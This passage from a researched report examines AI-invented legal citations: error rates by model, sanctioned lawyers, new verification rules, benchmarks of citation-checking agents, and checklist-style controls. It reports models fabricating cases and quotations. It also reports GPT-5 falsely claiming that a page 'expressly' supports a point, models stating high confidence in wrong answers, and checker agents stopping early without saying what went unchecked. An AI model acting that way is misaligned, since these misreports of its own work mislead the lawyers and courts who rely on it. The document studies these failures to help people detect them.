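| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 96% |
| Best GPT-4o release, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 53% |

The rise from 1.23% to 6.57% is unlikely to be due to chance. It would look smaller if GPT-5.1 were compared with the average earlier release instead of the best one, and GPT-5.1 was still much better than GPT-3.5. But a lawyer who expected each new model to be safer than the last would have been wrong.

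The newer models also gave users more to check, because they put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case GPT-3.5 chose more than 500 times, while the median was 105 for one GPT-4o model. An obscure case may fit the argument better, but a supervising lawyer is less likely to know it.

The experiment covers only free default models up to late 2025, so it can't give a rate for paid products or models released in 2026. In Demir's multiple-choice test, the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, most often chose a wrong holding when the right one was missing, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often among the text-generating models. This suggests that some newer models are more likely to abstain. The test doesn't measure how often they would invent a case while drafting a brief, and a comparable drafting test of the 2026 models is hard to find.

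It is also hard to tell which models the filers used. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries. About half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, usually without showing whether the lawyer had the latest version or a free one.

Even if models improve, the volume of AI-written text may grow faster than their error rates fall. Liu and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. If AI makes briefs cheaper, people may file more of them. GPT-5.1's rate of false citations was about a quarter of GPT-3.5's, so four times as many AI-written citations would contain about as many false ones as before.

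Models that invent fewer cases can still misdescribe real ones. Demir notes that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database involved a real authority cited for something it didn't support. Lawyers who see fewer obviously fake cases may check less, as people did in the experiments on rare errors. Better models will probably invent fewer cases per brief, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that they will make checking unnecessary.

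### Lawyers who carried on after a warning

Some judges have already concluded that mild punishments don't work, despite another common prediction that a few well-publicised punishments would frighten everyone else into checking. In a February 2025 decision that Liu and colleagues quote, a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

The lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* kept submitting false citations while the judge was considering his punishment. After he filed the brief with 14 invented cases in June 2025, Judge Failla ordered him to explain. According to Greenberg Traurig, his explanation appeared to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. Failla warned him that new technology didn't excuse him from verifying his cases. He then submitted a proposed reply brief with another invented case.

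In August, he admitted under oath that he had relied on AI. Failla wrote that he had repeatedly refused to verify the results, though she did not oppose using AI for legal research. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial.

According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge later ordered the attorney to pay the lawyers who had exposed the false citations, noting that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

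In *LiveVideo*, a lawsuit in the same federal court in Manhattan, false citations continued even after the judge imposed sanctions. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes three rulings. In August 2025, a magistrate judge found that one of the plaintiff's filings still contained a line beginning "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The plaintiff's lawyer had let other people use his court login to file papers he hadn't written or reviewed.

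In September, Judge Dale Ho imposed a financial penalty on the lawyer and the plaintiff, referred the lawyer to the court's grievance committee and restricted further motions. The plaintiff still filed a flurry of motions. In June 2026, Ho found that nearly all of them showed signs of AI fabrication, including invented cases and leftover prompts. The plaintiff's opposition to the new request for sanctions also cited invented cases.

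*LiveVideo* is weaker evidence about AI sanctions than it appears. The 2025 penalties were for an improper lawsuit and the lawyer's neglect of his duties, and the AI text served mainly as proof of the neglect. The judge also found a years-long pattern of abusive litigation. Someone who ignores an order limiting what they may file is unlikely to heed a warning to check citations.

Other lawyers ignored warnings before they were punished. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal discussed by the New York State Bar Association, a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations, many of them cited after the lawyer had been alerted to the problem. At oral argument, the lawyer pointed out that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the false ones.

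In another case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000.

### Whether sanctions deter everyone else

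These cases show that sanctions and warnings fail to stop some people. They can't show how many other lawyers started checking, because a lawyer who reads about *Flycatcher* and then checks every citation doesn't appear in the database. Only five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, although one of them, William Panichi, appeared in four within 30 days. This doesn't show that punishment reformed the lawyers who appeared only once, because her sample gave most of them little time to be caught again.

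A penalty deters lawyers only if they know about it, think they might get caught, and consider it worse than checking their citations. Many of the lawyers Pfefferkorn studied had not understood that the AI tools could be wrong. If they missed three years of news stories about fake citations, they may not hear about a larger fine imposed on another lawyer either.

For lawyers who do weigh the cost, the usual fine is small. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000. Suppose a lawyer values an hour of work at $300 and has a long appellate brief that needs an hour of database lookups. A $3,000 fine makes the $300 lookups worthwhile if skipping them brings at least a 10% chance of the fine. The full set of checks might take 30 hours, or $9,000, so on money alone, the typical fine wouldn't justify them even if the lawyer were certain to get caught.

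Lawyers can lose much more than the fine. Vaquill counted 116 entries with a professional sanction, and a public order can drive away a lawyer's clients for years. In November 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland and lied to a judge about where she got them. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that she had also misrepresented real cases. The AI errors were only part of the misconduct, and she owed more than $647,000 in judgments.

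The largest penalties also depend heavily on what the lawyer does after getting caught. Adam Feldman reviewed 100 recent US cases from Charlotin's database, all involving lawyers. *After the Hallucination* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that nearly every case with a highly significant error led to serious consequences. They were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or added new errors, and much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the mistake.

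Leniency for lawyers who confess quickly is sensible, and it gives them a strong reason to be honest. But it also gives them less reason to check their briefs before filing, because they can still expect leniency if they don't.

The timing of the largest penalties makes it tempting to credit them with the fall in cases after March 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* counts at least $145,000 in US sanctions in the first quarter. Nearly all of it came in March, from $109,700 in sanctions and costs in Oregon and a $30,000 fine from the Sixth Circuit. (The count is incomplete. It has only $250 for February, when the *Fletcher* lawyer alone had to pay $2,500.)

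The fall came too soon after the large March penalties for them to explain much of it. In *Flycatcher*, the sanctions decision came eight months after the brief. If other cases take about that long, decisions from April to June mostly concern briefs filed before March. If the penalties do deter lawyers, there should later be fewer decisions about briefs filed after them. Researchers could test this by sorting cases by the date the brief was filed, once the slow cases have been decided.

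### What new rules add to Rule 11

Some courts and judges require lawyers to file a certificate about their use of AI or their checking of citations. States have also begun to write the duty to verify into their rules and laws. Rule 11 applies only in federal courts, so the state measures are partly meant to cover state courts. It is less clear whether the new wording requires anything that Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry" didn't already.

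| Measure | Requirement | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida court rules | Filings must verify that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited | Adopted |
| California S.B. 574 | Lawyers must personally verify every citation and disclose the use of AI in court documents | Signed September 30; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California State Bar's candor rule | Lawyers would have to verify that authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed |
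| Texas | Signers would represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |

Florida's change, described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), sets a clear minimum by requiring lawyers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Under Rule 11, a lawyer can argue about which checks were reasonable in the time available, but a lawyer who has to verify that a case exists can't reasonably argue that there was no need to look it up. However, a lawyer could read Florida's wording as covering names and page numbers but not whether the case supports the argument.

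The Texas proposal, as Demir summarises it, also covers quotations and holdings. It would have applied to the Dove Cay filing, which cited real cases but included two fake quotations. Its weak point is the word "fabricated", because a lawyer could argue that the incorrect description of *Three Arrows* in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion was not made up.

California's law seems to add the most. According to Medeiros and Ross's *AI in Litigation*, it requires lawyers to verify citations personally and forbids them to delegate the practice of law to AI. The verification requirement should prevent a signing lawyer from relying on a paralegal's cite-check, as Rollo did in Delaware. The law will also take up senior lawyers' time, as the Ninth Circuit's approach in *Lnu* does.

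The State Bar's proposal would add a similar duty to the professional conduct rules, so a lawyer could be disciplined for failing to verify even if they hadn't knowingly lied. Separately, California requires its courts to adopt policies on their own use of generative AI, including how to handle hallucinated output.

Federal appeals courts have taken different approaches to AI certificates. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring them throughout the circuit and decided against it. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required them from one firm for two years.

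The main argument for certificates is that they specify a task at the moment of filing. A local lawyer asked to certify that every case exists may ask the lead lawyer to say who checked them. Neither local lawyer in *Withers* asked this. If a specific certificate is false, a judge may also find bad faith more easily, because the lawyer can't claim to have misunderstood the duty.

However, lawyers already sign a certification for every filing under Rule 11, and the lawyers in these cases signed without checking. They could sign a second one in a few seconds, again without doing the hours of checking. In Skitka's experiment, telling people they had to verify the machine's instructions had no significant effect on their errors. Pfefferkorn wants every court to require a declaration that lawyers understand the risks of AI, but she expects some to sign it and file false citations anyway.

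A rule works better if lawyers have to open the source to comply. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Shay Elbaum to require lawyers and pro se litigants to attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. This would expose many invented cases before the judge relied on them, though filers could comply without reading the attachments.

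No one has published a before-and-after comparison for any of these rules. Researchers could do one for California by comparing filings there before and after its rule takes effect in January 2027 with filings in a state that didn't change its rules.

### More false citations, or more use and better detection?

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still doubt that the problem is getting worse. More people use AI and more judges look for its errors, so the count would rise even if AI-assisted briefs had become more accurate. The number of database entries depends on several things multiplied together:

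> entries = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share caught × share a court discusses × share that reaches the database

If the number of AI-assisted filings, the share caught and the share that reaches the database each rose by 20%, the count would rise by 73%, even if AI-assisted filings contained false citations no more often than before. That is slightly more than the increase in monthly decisions between 2025 and 2026.

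AI use, detection of false citations and reporting of them have probably all increased. In the industry survey that Robinson and colleagues cite, the share of legal professionals using AI roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. US entries for lawyers in Charlotin's database rose much faster, from 4 to 207, so wider use alone can't explain the increase. Lawyers who already used AI may now use it for more of their work, and judges now know what to look for. Charlotin also gets cases from volunteers and has built an automated reference checker.

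The total also depends on who is counting and what they include. The Straits Times reported that Charlotin had 59 British cases in June 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in late October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Some of the difference comes from the four months between the counts, but neither total measures how many British filings had false citations.

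The database can't show whether AI-assisted filings are becoming less reliable, because nobody knows the rate of false citations per filing, which may even have fallen. But a rising number of cases still means more work for judges and opponents, whatever the cause. If better detection explains much of the rise, courts must have missed many false citations in earlier years, and some of those may have influenced rulings.

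### Data that would settle it

Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, according to Lawyer Ex Machina. This would produce a more complete count of sanctions than volunteers can, but it would leave out errors nobody catches and wouldn't show how many filings used AI.

To measure the rate directly, researchers would have to draw random samples of briefs from the same courts in different periods and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained. They would also need a sample from before ChatGPT, because people made up citations then too, though rarely. Liu and colleagues mention a 2009 court order that discusses a made-up citation.

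The samples would have to be large. If 1% of briefs in one period contained an invented case and 2% did in another, researchers would need about 2,300 briefs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Looking up every citation would take roughly 1,000 hours per period, assuming 40 citations a brief and 40 seconds a lookup. Researchers would also need paid databases, since CourtListener lacked about a tenth of the citations in the older briefs. Checking whether each case supports the argument would take far longer, so they would probably do that for a smaller sample.

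Random samples would give the rate of false citations across all briefs. To get the rate for AI-assisted briefs, researchers also need to know which briefs lawyers wrote with AI. California's disclosure requirement could provide that information from January 2027 for lawyers who comply. Lawyers who ignore it may well be the ones who don't check their citations, so researchers should also sample briefs without a disclosure.

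## Automatic citation checkers and their errors

Looking up citations by hand is slow for researchers, lawyers and court clerks, so several companies now sell software that automates part of the work. In tests, the best checkers find almost all invented cases but are much less reliable at judging whether a real case supports a claim.

### How a checker works

A checker first extracts every citation from the document. Full citations follow a fixed format, but lawyers usually shorten a citation after its first appearance. One brief in Liu and colleagues' tests cited "Mohawk, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09". That decision starts on page 599, so a lookup of page 608 found nothing, and the software had to work out where the decision began.

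The checker then looks up each citation in a database and compares the case name there with the one in the brief. This needs no legal judgment, but the software has to allow for abbreviations. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes how one product marked a valid citation as invalid because the brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the database had "United States Department of Justice".

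Next, the checker opens the decision and searches for the quoted words, which an ordinary text search can do. Checking whether the case is still good law takes a citator. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepards and KeyCite* (2026) covers a new one from the software company Filevine. The company says its citator assesses the passage a user selects, while others apply their warnings to whole opinions. If it works as described, it would help with decisions that a later court has overruled on only one point.

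The last step is to judge whether the decision supports the claim. A lookup can't determine this, so checkers use a language model, which can make mistakes similar to those of the model that wrote the brief.

### The Princeton benchmark

To measure how well this works, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal passages. They took 1,000 of them from 245 of the pre-ChatGPT briefs described earlier and planted errors in half of those, such as giving a real case another case's name, moving a pincite to an earlier page, or replacing one or two words of a quotation with synonyms. The other 300 passages were language models' descriptions of what a case decided. The researchers checked these on Westlaw and found only 42 correct. Across the whole set, 1,107 of 4,499 citations were false.

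They tested the checkers on 390 of the passages. Most of the models worked as agents that could look up citations on CourtListener, search the opinions and search the web, with up to 30 steps per passage. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, used its own software with similar tools. In the table, recall is the share of the errors a checker found, and precision is the share of its alarms that were real errors.

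| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without any lookups | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

The GPT-5 agent found the most errors, but more than half of its alarms were false. Claude Code's alarms were correct much more often, but it missed over a third of the errors. Lookups raised GPT-5's recall by 26 percentage points, so asking a chatbot to read over a brief is a poor substitute for using a checker with a database. The three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher* didn't catch the invented cases. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

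How often an agent found an error depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | GPT-5's recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 100% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% |

The perfect score on non-existent citations somewhat overstates performance. The researchers made those citations by inventing reporter series names, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which an experienced lawyer might notice without looking anything up. But the citation for *Varghese*, the invented case in *Mata*, used a real series and a real page.

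The planted misquotes were probably harder to catch than most of those in court filings, because they kept the meaning and changed only a word or two. GPT-5 still found nearly all of them. A checker that good would probably have caught the two fictitious quotations in the Dove Cay filing.

The agents also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief cited a case as 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659.

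### Citations that the checker never checked

About 37% of the errors GPT-5 missed got through because it reached the 30-step limit. It often wasted steps, repeating an identical citation lookup in about 40% of the passages. When a search found nothing, it tended to search again instead of treating the case as one that might be fake.

Another 31% of the misses came from unreliable behavior. Sometimes the agent stopped before checking every citation, overlooked part of the text that went with a citation, or gave its answer in the wrong format.

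These failures are worrying because the passages were short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. If a checker stops early and lists only the problems it has found, the lawyer can't tell an unchecked citation from a correct one.

A useful report would list every citation and what the software did with it. LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes a product meant to give law firm partners such a record before they sign a filing. Clearbrief says the record shows that its software has verified every legal and factual citation. A partner would still need to know whether "verified" means that the case exists or that it supports the claim.

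### Real cases that look fake

The test passages contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener searches did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. The weaker models seem to have treated a failed search as proof that the citation was invented.

GPT-5 did better by searching the web when it couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, on CourtListener. It found a federal court document that cited the case and reasonably concluded that the case was real. But this method would become less reliable if more false citations got into court documents, because a false citation in one document could then seem to confirm the same citation in another.

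Better models can't fully solve this problem, because some of the text they need is behind a paywall. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, which partly explains the low scores on pincites.

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. PACER, the federal courts' system, charges by the page, and a search on a commercial service can cost up to $100. A checker built on a paid database would avoid many of the false alarms, but people who can afford one can also look up the cases themselves. People without lawyers, who file most of the known false citations, are the least likely to have access to such a database.

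Checking is simpler in Canada, where the country's law societies maintain CanLII, a non-profit that offers free judgments from all Canadian courts. Its coverage since 2001 is generally complete. In a 2025 decision that Liu and colleagues quote, an Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't assume that checking is that simple. Free access makes checking cheaper for both people and software, but it doesn't ensure that anyone checks.

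### When most citations are correct

A checker's precision also depends on what share of the citations are false. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are false, probably a far higher share than in most briefs. Suppose that only 2% are false, and that Claude Code catches false citations and wrongly flags correct ones at the same rates as in the test.

The published figures don't include the share of correct citations that Claude Code wrongly flags, but it can be estimated. Of 1,000 benchmark citations, about 246 are false, and Claude Code would find 62.8% of those, or 154. If these make up 76.1% of its alarms, it raises about 203 alarms, and 49 of them are false. That is 6.4% of the 754 correct citations.

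| Per 1,000 citations | 24.6% false | 2% false |
|---|---|---|
| False citations | 246 | 20 |
| Real alarms (62.8% of false citations) | 154 | 13 |
| Correct citations | 754 | 980 |
| False alarms (6.4% of correct citations) | 49 | 63 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 76% | 17% |

So roughly one alarm in six would be real. This figure is approximate because Liu and colleagues counted flagged pieces of text rather than citations, and one citation can have several. For GPT-5, the same method gives a rougher figure of about one in 25.

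A checker may be good enough even if only one in six of its alarms is real. The average brief in the Princeton collection had 87 citations, and at these rates Claude Code would flag six or seven of them, about one correctly. A lawyer can investigate seven citations much faster than 87. But after dismissing five false alarms, the lawyer may not look carefully at the sixth.

The errors that a checker misses are a bigger problem. If each citation has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a brief with 87 citations has an 83% chance of containing at least one false citation. If the lawyer investigates every alarm and corrects every error that Claude Code finds, the chance is still 48%. With GPT-5 it would fall to about 24%, but the lawyer would have to investigate roughly 35 alarms. A lawyer who treats the unflagged citations as safe could easily be worse off than one who checks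 everything by hand.

### Judging whether a case supports the claim

Lack of access to the text doesn't fully explain the missed pincites. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Bloomberg researcher Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs and replaced either the whole case or only the page number. Verma then gave the cited page to 14 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked whether it supported the claim.

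The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Some of the wrong pages may have supported the claim by chance. Three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time, so the models' true scores may be a little better.

In one example, Verma took a passage that quoted a court decision about a casino company on the need to read statements "in context", and changed the cited page from 364 to 371. Page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified it by quoting a sentence about context that isn't on that page. About two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted came with a similar claim that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" supported the point. A lawyer could easily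 take such an explanation as evidence that the software had found the passage.

A checker could have avoided many of these mistakes without legal judgment. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a word-for-word quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. A checker should therefore run a text search first and use the model only for questions the search can't answer.

Verma also told the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. On court opinions, the share of wrong pages GPT-5 caught rose from 56% to 69%, but the share of correct citations it flagged also rose, from 12% to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarms tripled, from 12% to 36%. The instructions had mostly made the models more likely to flag any citation, whether it was right or wrong.

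Models also sometimes approve claims that a decision doesn't address. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court and asked them to judge 3,396 short claims about those decisions. The models approved 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted, but 15.4% of those it didn't address.

For example, one claim described a case as an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law the defendant broke. Most of the models approved the claim using outside knowledge of what that law covers. Many lawyers would probably approve it too, since it describes the law accurately, so the test is stricter here than ordinary practice. But relying on outside knowledge could also lead a model to approve a correct statement of law that doesn't appear in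 the cited case.

The models also misjudged 14% of the claims that attributed the majority's view to a dissent, or the reverse.

### Asking a second model

The models in this test often made different mistakes. At least three of the seven misjudged each of 290 claims, but only eight claims were misjudged by all seven. A person should therefore probably check any citation on which two models disagree.

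Demir tested this idea in October 2026 with the multiple-choice questions about holdings described earlier. Besides the six text-generating models, the test included four "decision models", which are built on language models but give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions where the right one was missing, compared with at least 38% for the text-generating models. But it declined to answer 26% of the questions that did include the right holding, while none of the text-generating models declined more than 8%.

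Demir then accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model called pplx-decider chose the same option. Any other question would go to a person.

| Share of all questions | Gemini alone | Both models must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong holding accepted | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review by a person | 3.0% | 12.7% |

Requiring agreement halved the wrong citations and added about 1% to the computing cost. Whether that is worth the extra reviews depends on how bad a wrong citation is. If one wrong citation costs as much as k unnecessary reviews, the cost per 100 questions is:

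> Gemini alone: 18.4k + 3.0
>
> both models: 9.4k + 12.7

The two are equal when k is about 1.1, meaning a wrong citation is about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Above that, requiring agreement is the better choice. In court, a wrong citation is usually much worse than an unnecessary review. Demir found that if it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person.

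Asking a single model how confident it is doesn't work nearly as well without careful tuning. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, when none of the holdings offered was right and GPT-6 Luna chose one anyway, its reported confidence averaged 91%.

The test used mostly small, cheap models and left the right holding out of 31% of the questions. If nearly all the citations in a brief are correct, a second model has fewer errors to prevent but can still cause unnecessary reviews. Even with both models, more than 9% of the questions ended in a wrong citation.

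### Tests of commercial checkers

Commercial checkers usually combine a database with a language model. ABA Journal describes several, including BriefCatch's RealityCheck, which checks for invented cases, false quotations, and inaccurate descriptions of real cases. Independent tests of these products are hard to find.

BriefGlance's *Legal Tech Fights Back Against AI’s Courtroom ‘Hallucinations’* reports that BriefCatch ran its product RealityCheck on the brief that led to sanctions in *Fletcher v. Experian*. According to the company, RealityCheck found every error the court had mentioned and seven more. The result is encouraging, but the company chose a brief it already knew was full of errors, so the test can't show how the product would perform on a brief with one false citation among 87.

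The journalist at LawNext, who had no product to sell, tested LawDroid's CiteCheck AI in June 2025 and found that it caught the fake citations. It also flagged valid ones whose style differed from the database, which the journalist considered an acceptable tradeoff. The product checked only cases, so it would have missed a false quotation from a statute, like the one in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion. This was one person's test, and the product may have changed since.

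The best model for a larger test is the study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. A similar test of citation checkers would use whole briefs in which nearly all the citations are correct, and would keep the briefs secret from the companies selling the checkers until the test ended. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies could use LePhantomCite to compare products before buying one. That would be a good start, but LePhantomCite's passages are public, so a company could adjust its product to do well on them.

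### Screening by courts

Judges Neals and Wingate say their chambers run a checker on their own draft rulings. Courts could do the same with every brief as it arrives, but it is hard to find one that does.

A court that screened every brief would face the base-rate problem on a much larger scale. If it received 1,000 briefs with 40 citations each and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the correct ones, it would get about 2,500 false alarms. Automatically rejecting flagged briefs would punish many people who had done nothing wrong. Asking the filer for a copy of each flagged case would be fairer.

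National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes that lawyers and litigants attach a copy of every case they cite. The federal courts' electronic filing system would then compare the attachments with the list of authorities in the brief. The software wouldn't need a paid database because the filer would supply the text, with page numbers if the copy has them.

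Software that compares a brief only with the brief's attachments can't detect fake attachments. ChatGPT made up the copies of opinions that LoDuca gave the court in *Mata*. The court would also have to compare each copy with an official source.

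## Procedures that stop unchecked output

A blocking control stops work until somebody completes a required step. One example is a filing system that rejects briefs submitted without copies of the cases they cite. A declaration is a signed statement that somebody has completed the step, and the filing goes ahead whether or not the statement is true. Judge Wingate's rule that staff attach printed cases to draft rulings is a blocking control only if he rejects drafts without them.

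Courts have mostly chosen to require declarations. Florida's new rule requires one, including from people without lawyers (National Law Review). The 10th Circuit, a federal appeals court, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The court can't observe the review, so it will probably have to take the lawyer's word that it happened.

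Courts had more than 300 AI-specific standing orders in place by the end of 2025, according to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), and the number of reported false citations kept rising. The article concludes that certificates "change paperwork, not practice". That may be right, but the rise alone doesn't prove it, since lawyers were also using AI more.

### The surgical safety checklist

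Surgeons have better evidence than lawyers on what happens when a safety procedure becomes compulsory. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team uses it to confirm the patient's identity and the operation, among other points of care.

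In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the checklists were introduced with 106,000 afterwards.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
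| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, although almost all of the large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations.

One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted the reported compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach said a mandate may not work as well as a program that hospitals choose for themselves, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the pilot hospitals improved even without completing every item, so a change in their culture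 may have mattered more than the list.

The other explanation is that the pilot exaggerated the benefit. Urbach, Dimick and colleagues debated this in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Urbach and Dimick found it implausible that a list of steps, most of which modern hospitals already required, could halve deaths. Surgical deaths were falling anyway, so some of the drop in a before-and-after study may come from other improvements. The only published randomized trial at the time, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths.

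Haynes and Atul Gawande, who earns royalties from writing about checklists, replied that most of the Ontario patients had outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, which few people die from. They also said the study had measured results too soon. They cited a 39% fall in deaths in Scotland, where hospitals had careful support, and a 22% fall at South Carolina hospitals that completed a training program. Urbach and Dimick answered that deaths had not fallen in South Carolina as a whole, and that hospitals able to finish such a program probably differ from the rest.

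The Ontario result rules out a halving of the odds of death but not a modest benefit, because its margin of error runs from a 20% fall in those odds to a 3% rise. A lack of training is unlikely to explain the result, since 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational program or other special effort to introduce the checklist, though some of these may have been poor.

Both studies used checklists, so they don't directly compare a blocking control with a declaration. They do show that reported compliance can be nearly perfect with little measurable improvement. So even if everyone at a law firm signs the certificate, some may not be checking. Unlike a hospital, the firm can demand a copy of the source, which is harder to produce without doing the work than a tick in a box.

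### Drafts with the sources attached

The most useful control for blocking false citations in a brief is probably to attach a copy of each cited source to the draft, with the supporting passage highlighted. A drafter can't download a case that doesn't exist or highlight a quotation that isn't in the source. The highlighting also saves the next reader from searching a long opinion. Under this procedure, Poulton and Cottee at Pinsent Masons would have received the real Rule 12.37(5), which doesn't mention release.

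If saving and highlighting each source takes two minutes, a brief with 40 citations takes another 80 minutes, or less if the drafter does this during the research. The copies should come straight from a legal database or an official website, because a model can write a fake opinion, as in *Mata*. A careless drafter can still highlight a losing party's argument instead of the court's ruling.

In *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, an article on the New York State Bar Association's site, Rovini (2026) recommends getting the primary source for every cited case. The evidence for this practice is inferred from cases where it would have exposed the error. Federal appeals courts already require copies of some unpublished cases, according to Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* (2026). Invented cases still reached the Seventh and Ninth Circuits, so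 a requirement that covers only some cases doesn't stop invented ones outside it.

A lighter procedure requires linking each citation to its source. Oliver Roberts's proposed hyperlink rule has support, but Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* quotes ethics specialist Tyler Maulsby, who doubts that it would reduce fake citations. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) repeats a claim that Illinois will be the first court system to adopt such a rule. New York's Commercial Division has let its judges require links to legal authorities since 2020.

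The National Law Review model rule has large gaps. It exempts people without lawyers, who account for most of the known US cases. It also lets a court excuse a lawyer who certifies that linking would be an undue burden. A link can also lead to a real case that doesn't support the argument, as the article admits. The rule is only a proposal, and nobody has published a test of it.

### A named checker and a log

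A cite-check is more likely to happen if one named person is responsible for it and has no other job on the brief. That person should read the cited passage and decide what it establishes before looking at the sentence in the brief, because someone who reads the brief first already knows what they are supposed to find.

"Fact-checking" is too vague an instruction. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) describes Jason Greaves, a partner who used Claude to draft a motion under "tight time constraints" and then sent it to an associate for fact-checking. Greaves reviewed the cases only in general terms, and neither lawyer caught the invented quotations.

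The law firm Gordon Rees (2025) had required its lawyers to verify AI output since 2023, but one of them, Cassie Preston, still filed false citations in the bankruptcy of an Alabama hospital. She told the judge that she had not checked the citations as well as she should have. In September 2025, the firm adopted a more specific policy that requires a check of the whole brief before filing, including whether the citations "reflect what the cases actually say".

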